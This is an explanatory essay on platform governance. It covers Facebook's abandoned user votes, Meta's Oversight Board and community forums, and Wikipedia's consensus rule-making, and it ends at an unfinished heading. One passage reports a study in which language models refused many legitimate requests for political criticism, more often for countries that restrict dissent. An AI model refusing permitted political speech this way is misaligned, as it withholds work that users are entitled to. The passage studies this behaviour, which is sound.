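Facebook had announced a review of the procedure when the June vote opened. Elliot Schrage, its vice-president for communications and public policy, gave two reasons in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*. The company had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million, and it now answered to regulators. A settlement with the FTC required regular audits of its privacy practices, the Irish authority had examined its handling of data, and it had just gone public, which put it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

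On 21 November Facebook proposed to end the votes and keep only the comments. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage added a third reason, that the trigger "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality". Users could still comment for seven days on significant changes. They could also send questions to Egan and watch webcasts in which she answered some of them. Facebook also promised extra notices by e-mail.

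Some evidence supports the complaint about quality. Engelmann and colleagues used software to sort by topic 5,269 comments posted around the time of the final vote. They found many copied declarations about ownership of personal data, often unrelated to the proposals. Some people wrongly believed that posting such a declaration would stop Facebook from using their information.

But this problem came from how Facebook triggered votes. Each comment also counted as a request for a vote, so anyone who wanted a vote had a reason to post a comment, however short or repetitive. On LambdaMOO, players debated a petition on its mailing list and signed it separately. Facebook could have kept the votes and added a way to sign for them. The argument about regulators also has a gap, because regulators can check whether a policy is legal and whether the company follows it, but they do not ask users which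 of several legal policies they would prefer.

EPIC and another privacy group, the Center for Digital Democracy, wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the whole proposal. It would also have let Facebook share data with affiliated companies, such as Instagram, and replaced the setting that controlled who could send a user messages. According to EPIC's *Privacy Groups Ask Facebook to Withdraw Proposed Changes* (2012), the groups argued that the changes created privacy risks, might be illegal and would "violate your previous commitments to users about site governance". They also cited Facebook's settlement with the FTC, which barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. According to the letter as quoted by Consumer Watchdog, the settlement also required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information with a third party. The settlement gave the groups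 a stronger argument than the 2009 promise alone, because a regulator could enforce it.

Facebook's proposal to end user voting drew more than 20,000 comments, so the company had to put it to a vote, which ended on 10 December. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) gives the count as 589,141 for the existing documents and 79,731 for the new ones. The 88% is a share of those who voted, who were fewer than one in a thousand users. Voters also had to accept or reject all the changes together, so the result can't be used to tell how many cared mainly about keeping the vote and how many objected to sharing data with Instagram.

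Facebook adopted the changes the next day. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage told critics that the company had publicised the vote through e-mails and news feeds, and that less than one per cent of users had taken part. He also said that comments and talks with regulators had led the company to clarify its wording on privacy controls and on sharing data within the corporate group. He did not say that the company would reconsider ending the votes, but offered notice and comment as the core of the process from then on.

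Facebook followed its written procedure to the end, whereas LambdaMOO's wizards had announced that they were taking power back before the players voted on it. Under the 30 per cent quorum, Facebook could abolish user votes even if most voters objected, as long as turnout fell short of the quorum.

Facebook kept posting new rules for users to discuss after the votes ended. It was still doing so in 2018, when Zuckerberg was discussing an independent "supreme court" for content disputes, an idea that led to the Oversight Board. Robertson found that anyone who wanted to know what had changed had to look up the old policies and compare them with the new ones.

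## Why did fewer than one Facebook user in a hundred vote?

Writers disagree about who was to blame for the low turnout in Facebook's votes. In *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta*, Frazier (2024) quotes a commentator who blamed users because they "apathetically failed to exercise those rights". Frazier blames Facebook, which he thinks designed the system to fail. Users may also have never heard about the vote, or found voting too much work for so small a chance of changing anything. More than one of these explanations can be true, and what explains the low turnout does not always explain why the votes had no force.

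### Did users not care?

BuzzFeed's *Facebook Democracy Is Dead* attributed the low turnout to users who "lack the conviction to vote". Voting took a few clicks, and users were clicking "like" more than 2.7 billion times a day.

Few Facebook users voted, but many were plainly worried about their data. In November 2012 they were pasting declarations about it onto their own profiles and into Facebook's comment pages. In *Facebook makes it official*, Dash (2012) guessed that hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, had expressed this concern. He read the declarations as a sign that users did not trust the company.

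This is good evidence that users cared about privacy, but weaker evidence that they cared about the vote. Pasting a declaration takes seconds, friends see it, and many people believed it would work at once. Voting on two policy documents had none of these advantages.

### What a vote cost and what it could achieve

To cast an informed vote, a user had to find the ballot, open a separate voting application and compare the old documents with the new ones. In 2009, the Los Angeles Times estimated that the reading would take an hour. *Your Voice–Your Vote?* (Schaeffer, 2012) reports that in June 2012 the new privacy policy alone was 37,000 characters long and had no summary. That is about 6,000 words, or 25 minutes of reading, not counting the old version.

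Economists compare this effort with the expected benefit, which is the benefit of winning multiplied by the chance that one vote changes the result. Suppose a user would pay $10 to keep the old policy, and one vote had a one in 10 million chance of deciding the matter. The expected benefit is then a ten-thousandth of a cent. A public-spirited user might count everyone else's benefit too. If keeping the policy was worth one cent to each of about a billion users, the total is $10 million and the expected benefit of voting is $1. That might justify a few minutes' effort but hardly an hour's. The real chance was far smaller than one in 10 million, because a single vote could not matter unless hundreds of millions of other people also voted.

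The calculation can't be the whole explanation, because one vote almost never decides a national election either, yet 37.8 per cent of Americans of voting age voted in the 2010 congressional elections. People vote out of duty or habit, or because others expect it of them, and campaigns spent about $4 billion that year persuading them. Facebook's vote had no comparable campaigns. Users could also have skipped the reading and followed a privacy group's advice, in which case voting would have taken only a few clicks.

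### Did users know about the vote?

Critics of the June 2012 vote said Facebook had hardly announced it. Schaeffer wrote that only the 2 million people who followed the company's Site Governance page received a notification. Schrems said Facebook in effect "hid the polling center". Computerwoche reported Facebook's reply that it had shown users nearly a billion promotional messages and that voters could tell their friends they had voted. If Facebook's figure is right, the company received roughly one vote for every 2,900 messages.

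For the December vote Facebook also e-mailed its users, but some missed the message or distrusted it. A spokesperson said the company had e-mailed more than a billion users, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Guynn (2012), in *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote*, confirmed that the e-mails asked users to vote on "global site governance", a phrase she had to explain to readers. Some people found the message in a spam folder or in Facebook's little-used "other messages" folder, in some cases a day after voting had closed. Graham Cluley reported in *Facebook Data Use Policy email sparks security fear amongst some users* that others suspected a genuine e-mail about the policy changes was a scam or a virus.

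The spam complaints come from the 5,269 comments that Engelmann and colleagues analysed, the most detailed evidence on what users thought. People had left them under four Facebook posts about the proposal of 21 November, the opening of the vote on 3 December, its close on 10 December and the result a day later. The researchers used software to find groups of words that tended to occur together. They chose 11 groups, or topics, because the topics overlapped least at that number. Five were in English, four in German, one in Spanish and one in a mix of English and German.

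They sorted the topics into three themes:

- Users complained about a lack of notice. One had spent six days telling friends about the vote and reported that over 99 per cent of them had known nothing of it.
- Users demanded that Facebook move the vote to Our Policy, Schrems's campaign website.
- Users objected to Facebook's data practices by citing copyright or data protection law, often in copied declarations.

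The second theme may rest on a misreading. The comment that users pasted asked for a vote "about the demands on" the campaign's website. This probably refers to the demands Schrems's group had listed there, and doesn't necessarily mean that users distrusted Facebook to count the votes.

A more basic limit is that the study covers only people who found one of Facebook's posts and commented on it, while most non-voters did neither. The comments show that some users missed the notices, but not how many. The researchers also removed all non-Latin characters, so comments in Arabic, Hindi or Russian could not form a topic.

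One of their criticisms gets the dates wrong. Facebook published its proposal on 21 November 2012, the day before Thanksgiving (Federal Register, *Thanksgiving Day, 2012*, 2012), and voting began on 3 December. They write that Facebook scheduled the vote for 21 November, "exactly one week prior to Thanksgiving", when Americans would be travelling. Dash complained more accurately that the company had announced the plan late on the eve of the holiday and allowed only a few days for comments. But users still posted almost three times the number of comments needed to force a vote, so the holiday can't explain the turnout in December.

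Poor notice probably kept many people away, but it cannot account for most of the shortfall. If only one in a hundred e-mails was read, 10 million people knew about the vote, 15 times as many as took part. The December vote drew about 326,000 more people than the June one. Even if the e-mails brought in all of them, that is one extra vote for every 3,000 e-mails, and the proposal to abolish voting must have attracted some of those people by itself.

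### What Facebook's own tools could have done

Facebook had better ways of getting people to vote than e-mail. On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, it took part in an experiment on 61 million American adults who logged in. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided these users into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Some 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

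Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, including votes by close friends of the people who saw it.

Facebook ran a similar experiment at the presidential election in November 2012, four weeks before its last user vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a smaller effect of 0.24 points, or about 270,000 extra votes when the effect on friends is included. BuzzFeed concluded that Facebook could "easily cajole" 300 million people into voting on its rules if it wanted to.

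The experiments do not support a number that large. An increase of 0.39 points among all 1.06 billion users would have added about 4 million votes, which is six times the actual turnout but little more than 1 per cent of the quorum. The click rate gives a higher estimate. Of those who saw their friends' faces, 20 per cent pressed "I Voted". If 20 per cent of all users had voted on Facebook's documents, the total would have been 212 million, still more than 100 million short. Both estimates are rough. Facebook's vote lasted a week rather than a day, so more people could have seen a banner, but reporting that one has voted is much easier than choosing between two policies, and the American elections already had the public's attention. The experiments do show that Facebook knew how to reach nearly every adult user in a country with a message at the top of the screen, and that friends' names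 and faces worked better than plain information.

### A quorum that rewarded staying away

Facebook measured its 30 per cent quorum against active users, people who had logged on in the previous 30 days. Engelmann and colleagues used a figure of 1.06 billion active users for December 2012, which makes the quorum 318 million votes. The vote fell about 317.3 million short. Each voter would have had to bring along about 474 other people to close the gap, but the average user in the 2010 experiment had only 149 Facebook friends.

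Facebook could adopt its proposal if turnout was low, so every abstention helped the company. A supporter could even harm the proposal by voting for it. Suppose 200 million users opposed the changes and 150 million supported them. If all of them voted, turnout would pass the quorum and the opponents would win with 57 per cent. If the supporters didn't vote, turnout would be only 200 million, too few to meet the quorum, and Facebook could adopt the changes.

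Stopping a small organised group from deciding for everyone else is a legitimate reason to have a quorum. But Facebook's 30 per cent quorum was far out of reach, and even a quorum of 1 per cent would have left all three results advisory.

Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, calls the threshold so unrealistic that it was irrational or, on a more cynical view, rigged. Frazier claims that Zuckerberg and others at Facebook knew the votes would never restrain the company. He infers this from the low odds of reaching the threshold and cites no internal document or witness. The inference is weak for the spring of 2009, when nobody had tried a vote on this scale, although the Cambridge researchers had already called the required turnout unrealistic. It is much stronger for 2012, because by then Facebook had seen a turnout of 0.33 per cent and had not changed the rule.

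The quorum is the whole reason the votes were not binding. Its effect on turnout is harder to judge, because it could discourage only people who knew about it. Many users probably never noticed the vote, and most of those who did probably saw little reason to take part. Better publicity could have brought in millions more voters without making the result binding.

### Would more voters have made a better decision?

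If 318 million people had voted and 88 per cent of them had opposed the changes, Facebook would have had to keep the old documents. That would have given users real power, but Gowder doubts the result would have meant much. In each vote, users had to give a single yes or no to long documents that covered many subjects.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Five voters consider three of the changes that Facebook proposed in November 2012, and each supports the package if they like at least two of its parts:

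| Voter | End user votes | Share data with Instagram | New message filters | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | For | Against | For |
| B | For | Against | For | For |
| C | Against | For | For | For |
| D | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| E | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Result | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

When several changes are put to a single vote, the package can pass even if a majority opposes each change in it. Facebook could have avoided this by asking a separate question about each change, especially the proposal to stop holding user votes.

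Gowder also warns of voting cycles, in which every option loses to some other option. Suppose there is also a compromise, which adopts the new documents but keeps user votes. A third of users rank the old documents first, the compromise second and the new documents last. Another third prefer the compromise, then the new documents, then the old. The rest prefer the new documents, then the old, then the compromise. Two-thirds of users then prefer the old documents to the compromise, two-thirds prefer the compromise to the new documents, and two-thirds prefer the new documents to the old. Whoever picks the two options on the ballot can therefore pick the winner. Facebook chose both options on its ballot, though nobody knows whether its users were divided this way.

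Finally, he sees no obvious reason why one worldwide majority should bind users from very different cultures when a platform could decide some questions separately for different groups.

### 668,872 volunteers or 1,000 people chosen by lot

A much smaller group can give a better picture of what users think if it is chosen at random. One kind of error, sampling error, comes from chance differences between the sample and all users, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If 88 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 users opposed a change, the true figure for all users would probably be within 2 percentage points of that. For a random sample of 668,872, the margin would be less than a tenth of a point.

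Facebook's voters, however, chose to take part rather than being sampled at random, and people who are angry about a change are more likely to vote than people who accept it. Having more volunteers does not reduce this selection bias. Suppose that opponents were ten times as likely to vote as supporters, with one opponent in 760 voting and one supporter in 7,600. Then only 42 per cent of users would have opposed the changes, even though 88 per cent of voters did. Nobody knows whether the bias was that large, and it cannot be worked out from the vote results.

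A survey of 1,000 people would have been more accurate, but most of them would not have read the documents. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, proposes to solve both problems with citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot and paid to study an issue before they decide. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* he works through an example about political advertising on Facebook in the United States:

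1. Zuckerberg gives a fixed sum to an impartial organisation, which runs the assembly.
2. He promises in advance to carry out any recommendation that wins, say, more than 70 per cent of the assembly's vote, or to explain in detail why Facebook is not following one that wins more than half.
3. The organisers invite politicians, campaigners, academics and company staff to argue for the policies they prefer.
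4. Facebook invites all its American users to put their names forward, and a lottery picks about 100 who together resemble the population.
5. The members spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and at least one more discussing it in small groups with trained facilitators. They then vote on each proposal separately.

The whole process could take less than three months. Assembly members have more reason to take part than Facebook users did, because each holds one vote in 100 rather than one in a billion and is paid for the reading. Members can also draft and amend proposals instead of having to accept or reject a bundle that the company wrote. Ovadya points to assemblies that helped governments settle policy on abortion in Ireland and nuclear power in South Korea. Meta later tried something similar in its community forums.

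Selection bias can return in his fourth step, because only people who volunteer enter the lottery. Organisers can balance the group by age, sex or region, but they cannot easily correct for volunteers' greater interest in the subject. An assembly of 100 is also so small that, under a simple lottery, a minority that makes up 1 per cent of users would have no member more than a third of the time, unless the organisers reserved seats.

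Members also depend on what experts tell them. Engelmann and Herzog, in *What would it take to turn Facebook into a democracy?*, point out that the people who best understand how Facebook uses data work for Facebook, and that only other experts can check what they say. The paper suggests independent review bodies. It also warns about people with several accounts. Such accounts would be a problem in a lottery as well as a vote, since each extra one gives its holder another chance of being selected.

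Users who never get a seat may see no reason to accept the decision of 100 strangers. Ovadya proposes broadcasting the hearings and relying on people to recognise someone like themselves among the members. That is plausible in one country but harder on a platform where users share no common language and some live under governments that punish dissent. He therefore recommends starting with a national issue.

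Another weakness is that the proposal relies on the company's promise. In Ovadya's milder version, Facebook only has to explain a refusal, so the assembly's vote would be advisory. In either version, the company can decline to call another assembly. Gowder is sympathetic to the idea but would put such assemblies within permanent councils that also include non-users and platform workers. He argues that workers' inside knowledge could help outsiders hold a company to its commitments, which an assembly that disbands after three months is poorly placed to do.

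## What did Meta put in place of user votes?

Facebook's users lost their votes in December 2012, and for several years afterwards they could only comment on new rules. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has since created two other ways for outsiders to influence its decisions. The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is a group of appointed experts who review Meta's decisions about individual posts and, occasionally, whole accounts. Since 2022, Meta has also held community forums, in which hundreds or thousands of selected people discuss a question the company sets.

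Neither is a form of user voting. Lawfare, in *General Documents*, describes the board as functioning "more or less like a court". Users can bring complaints to it, but they don't elect its members or decide its cases.

### Who appoints the board

Facebook let Kate Klonick, a law professor, watch its staff design the board, and she published a history of the project in the Yale Law Journal in 2020. She traced the idea to Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who suggested it to the company in early 2018. Facebook published a charter in September 2019 and set up a trust the next month to hold the board's money. The trust owns a company that hires the board's staff and contracts with its members, so none of them work for Meta.

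Facebook said in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that it would choose a small group of first members, who would help choose the rest. The board now finds its own new members. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a committee of members interviews candidates, the whole board votes on each one, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Anyone may recommend a candidate. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years.

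Meta selects the trustees, who approve appointments to the board. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, so Meta can't dismiss a member whose ruling it dislikes.

### How a complaint becomes a ruling

The bylaws set out these steps:

1. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post first appeals to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision, the user has 15 days to ask the board for a review. Both the author of a post and someone who reported it can do this. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.
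2. A committee of board members chooses which cases to hear, by majority vote.
3. Staff assign each case to a panel of five members, at random where possible. At least one comes from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel receives the user's statement and Meta's reasons, and it can consult outside experts.
4. The panel deliberates in private, and every member must vote. It drafts a decision with reasons and any dissenting views. The full board reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel.
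5. The board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing the case. Urgent cases take at most 30 days.
6. Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so would break the law. It has 60 days to respond publicly to any policy recommendations.

The binding part of an Oversight Board decision covers very little. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post itself. It also looks for identical posts in a similar context, but acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The board's recommendations to change a rule are only advisory, even though a rule change could affect billions of users. Its policy advisory opinions, which answer general questions from Meta, are also not binding.

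Meta also limits what users can bring to the board. They can appeal decisions about posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not about private messages, WhatsApp or items for sale. As with Facebook's old votes, users cannot use appeals to challenge how the company's software ranks posts.

The board has some protection against losing its powers. Meta needs the agreement of two-thirds of the board's members to remove a power that the bylaws' chapter on Meta's duties gives the board. Facebook's voters never had this protection. The chapter on users' appeals is less secure, because Meta can change it after consulting the board if the trustees consent.

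### Donald Trump's suspension

The board's best-known case began on 6 January 2021, while supporters of Donald Trump were attacking the US Capitol. Trump posted a video and then a written message that told them to go home but also praised them. Facebook removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it made the suspension indefinite.

Facebook referred the case to the board on 21 January. Trump's representatives sent the panel a statement, and members of the public submitted 9,666 comments. The panel put 46 questions to Facebook, which refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Among other things, the board had asked how the news feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The board could not force Facebook to answer. The current bylaws still let Meta withhold information that it considers unnecessary for the decision or that it has legal or privacy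 reasons to protect.

On 5 May the board upheld the original suspension, because Trump had broken Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence. But it found no basis in the company's rules for an indefinite suspension, which it called a "vague, standardless penalty". It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that followed its published rules.

According to Lawfare, Facebook at that time had 30 days to answer the board's recommendations. It replied on 4 June, setting Trump's suspension at two years and publishing a scale of penalties for public figures who break its rules during civil unrest. It restored his accounts in early 2023. The board forced Facebook to explain itself and set an end date, but Facebook wrote the new rule and chose the length of the suspension.

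### How much the board has changed

The board hears very few of the complaints it receives. In its first annual report, which ran to the end of 2021, the board reported more than a million appeals and 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta. The company's representatives had expected it to hear dozens of high-profile cases rather than thousands, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019).

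The share of rulings against Meta is a poor measure of how often its moderators make mistakes, because the board picks difficult and important cases. For the same reason, an ordinary user whose post is removed has almost no chance of a hearing.

Other outside bodies handle far more complaints. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified organisations. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases in which it could review the content. Platforms don't have to follow its decisions, whereas Meta must follow the board's rulings.

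The Oversight Board's recommendations have probably mattered more than its rulings. It had made 317 recommendations by the time of its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. The board classed 74 per cent of them as implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, things the company already did. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* shortened a similar figure to "implemented", which overstates the board's influence because the board didn't bring about practices that Meta had already adopted.

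After the Oversight Board recommended telling users when a government had asked Meta to remove their posts, the company made its notices more specific. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that nearly all users whose posts it restricts under local law now receive a notice. Meta also began labelling AI-generated content in response to the board's advice.

Supporters of the board value its published reasons as much as its results. *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that published decisions create precedents and give the public something to criticise. The Trump case supports this, because Facebook had no published scale of penalties for such a case until the board objected. The board's effect on consistency is harder to establish. Panels should generally follow earlier decisions, but Meta's moderators and software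 deal with almost every post without the board, and Meta decides how widely to apply each ruling.

### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The company would also wait for a user report before removing many kinds of rule-breaking posts, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

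Meta made these changes without the board's input, Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported. Meta could have asked the board for a policy advisory opinion first, but the bylaws leave that choice to the company. In April the board complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". According to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, the board had seen no public information on whether Meta had studied the human rights effects beforehand, and it urged the company to assess the possible harm.

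The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, called on the whole board to resign, arguing that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". Paolo Carozza, a board member, told Engadget that the board was already working on the new hate speech policy. Resigning would have embarrassed Meta, but it would also have ended the only outside rulings the company had agreed to obey.

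The episode supports the criticism that Meta decides how much the board can do. The board judges posts under Meta's policies and values, so when Meta relaxes a rule, it also changes the standard for later cases. The board also applies international human rights principles and can use them to recommend a stricter rule, but Meta can reject the recommendation. National courts likewise have to apply laws that a parliament has changed, but users can't replace Meta's management the way voters can replace a parliament.

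Meta replaced the American fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes, the system it copied from Twitter (now X). Volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This gives users influence over what readers see beside a post, but not over Meta's rules or whether the post stays up. In late 2025 the board agreed to advise Meta on introducing the system outside the United States. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Meta was planning to test it in 16 Latin American countries, and that the board saw benefits for free expression as well as risks.

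### The board's money and powers in 2026

Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. The company can't take this money back, and the trustees can spend it only on the board, as the Oversight Board explained when it announced the second payment. Meta therefore can't punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by suddenly withdrawing these funds, but it can still decline to give more.

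In 2026 Meta told Oversight Board members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Platformer's unnamed sources also said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and was referring fewer cases. In May, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced money to keep the board running through 2028 but left funding after that open. MediaPost reported the amount as $13 million, citing Reuters, but Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) said the board had not disclosed it.

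In June 2026 the board completed its first review of how Meta disables accounts, a review Meta had agreed to the year before. The board upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers that had repeatedly threatened a female journalist. It also found that users often don't learn which rule they have broken. LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process* describes the board's main proposal, a page where users could see their violations, penalties and options for appeal.

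Two cases about AI-made videos in September 2026 show the difference between a ruling and a recommendation. One video falsely showed a Scottish politician making a remark about refugees. Meta had left it up, partly because none of the outside organisations it trusts to flag posts had reported it. The other video was a television interview altered to ridicule a Muslim activist, and Meta's systems had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal. The board ordered Meta to remove both videos, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). The board also called Meta's rules for such videos "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. Meta had to remove the two videos, but it only had to respond to the recommendations about its rules.

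In October Meta wrongly disabled the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before nationwide demonstrations. The company blamed an automated response to unusual activity on the account. The leaders of the Oversight Board, which can't issue fines, published a statement criticising this mistake and Meta's handling of the Brazilian election. The same week, Brazil's highest electoral court doubled a daily fine on Meta for disobeying an order about how it displayed political content, as The National reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

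European regulators have also forced changes that the board could only have recommended. The European Commission found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta promised to fix this, and the Commission later made the promise legally binding and gave the company four months to comply, according to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*.

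The Oversight Board has tried to extend its work to AI developers, but so far it has no authority over them. For its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers put seven questions about political criticism to 10 language models from six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions included requests for protest flyers and poems criticising particular governments. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent all the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

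The board used only a small number of prompts and could not tell whether the difference came from the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. It advised developers to tell users when a law or government pressure has influenced an answer, but developers do not have to reply. The Oversight Board acknowledged in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that no other social media platform had followed Meta in accepting independent oversight. It nevertheless published an open letter to AI developers on 1 October 2026, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

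### Community forums

Meta's community forums come closer to asking ordinary users what they want. Most use Deliberative Polling, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs for the company. Researchers recruit a sample meant to resemble the population and survey its members. The participants then learn about the subject, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. Finally, they retake the survey so researchers can see how their views have changed.

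The first forum with Stanford, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality and drew more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. The next, in October 2023, was about generative AI. It had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Their main question was what principles should guide how generative AI deals with users.

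Social Media Today reported that most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. According to Meta's summary, most would also let chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, and would accept chatbots that seem human, as long as users know about it. These answers are specific enough to guide a product team.

The published change in general attitudes is less informative. Before the discussions, 49.8 per cent of the 393 American participants thought that AI had a positive impact. Afterwards more than half did, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. One or two people changing their minds would have been enough for a majority. Meta also can't infer from a more favourable view of AI which rules its chatbots should follow.

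Meta published the results and promised a similar forum in more countries (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). It held that forum in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa (*Community Forums*). This time the subject was AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. One question was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Some participants might have wanted to dispute the premise that agents should be proactive and personalised.

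Meta says it shares the findings with teams across the company to "inform product and policy decisions". This is a weaker promise than its commitment to answer the Oversight Board's recommendations publicly within 60 days. Unless Meta also publishes which of a forum's conclusions it accepted or rejected, and why, outsiders can't tell whether the participants changed a product or merely approved of what the company already planned to build.

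## How do Wikipedia's editors make rules, and who can overrule them?

Unlike Meta's forum participants, who could only give opinions, Wikipedia's volunteer editors write the rules, enforce them and judge disputes under them. They decide mainly by consensus, which on Wikipedia means weighing arguments against written policy rather than just counting votes. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit with about 650 employees, owns the servers and can overrule the editors. It has done so several times, and has sometimes backed down when enough editors objected.

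Each language edition makes most of its own rules. The English edition, the largest, had more than 46 million registered accounts in 2024, of which about 130,000 had been used in the previous 30 days (Steinsson 2025, *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*). It now has 818 administrators, down from about 1,000 in 2006. Administrators are volunteers who can block accounts and delete or lock pages. In October 2025, 15 editors sat on the edition's Arbitration Committee, the highest body for disputes about conduct.

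### One dispute from talk page to arbitration

An article might say that a former mayor resigned "in disgrace". If one editor cuts the last two words and another restores them, the two are supposed to stop editing the sentence and argue on the article's talk page, which is a public discussion page. Neither has authority over the other, even if one of them wrote the whole article. They have to show which version better fits Wikipedia's policies, mainly that articles must be neutral and based on reliable published sources. If someone suggests "resigned after an audit of city contracts" and both can accept it, the dispute is over. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, it is often better to accept an imperfect compromise than to fight for a preferred version, because the page can still be improved later.

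If editors can't agree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, take the dispute to a noticeboard or open a request for comment. A request for comment is a neutrally worded question on which any editor may comment, usually for about 30 days. Software adds it to a central list and alerts editors who have signed up for these notices.

Suppose 20 people respond. Twelve want to keep "in disgrace", mostly because, they say, everyone in the city knows it is true. The other eight point out that newspapers reported the audit and the resignation, but only a political opponent's blog used the phrase. An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then reads it and writes a closing statement. Under Wikipedia's guidance on closing discussions, the closer should look for "rough consensus, not perfect consensus" and make sure that the outcome complies with policy. The closer could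 therefore decide for the eight, even though they are outnumbered, because Wikipedia requires good sources for damaging claims about living people.

This gives closers considerable power, since they decide which arguments count and can decide against the majority. They have to explain their reasoning in public, and other editors can ask for a review if they think a closer misread the discussion. The larger side usually prevails when both sides have sound arguments. If a closer finds no consensus, the article generally keeps the wording it had before the dispute.

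Suppose one of the twelve kept restoring the phrase, insulted the others and commented from a second account to look like two people. Administrators can block that editor, but they have no special authority over what the article should say. If they can't resolve the problem, anyone may ask the Arbitration Committee to take the case. The arbitrators would rule on the editor's conduct, but not on whether the mayor resigned in disgrace. They collect evidence, mostly links to particular edits, and vote on findings and penalties. They can ban someone from a subject or from the whole site, and can remove an administrator's powers.

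### Changing a policy and choosing an administrator

Wikipedia's policies are pages that editors can change. Someone may correct a policy's wording without asking, but other editors will probably undo a substantial change that lacks support, so larger changes go through a request for comment, like the one about the mayor. Editors can also use their judgement in applying policies. Under one of the oldest, "Ignore all rules", they should disregard any rule that prevents them from improving or maintaining the encyclopedia. They can't use it to get around the Foundation's terms of use or copyright law.

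Editors choose administrators through a process that is closer to a vote. In a request for adminship, a candidate spends a week answering questions in public while other editors support or oppose the request and give reasons. Candidates with more than 75 per cent support normally succeed, and those with less than 65 per cent normally fail. When support falls between these figures, a small group of trusted editors called bureaucrats weighs the arguments. Since 2024 the English edition has also held elections by secret ballot, in which candidates need 70 per cent support. Around the same time, it introduced a recall procedure that lets 25 editors make an administrator seek approval again by signing a petition. Editors also elect arbitrators each year by secret ballot.

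### How editors took power from the founder

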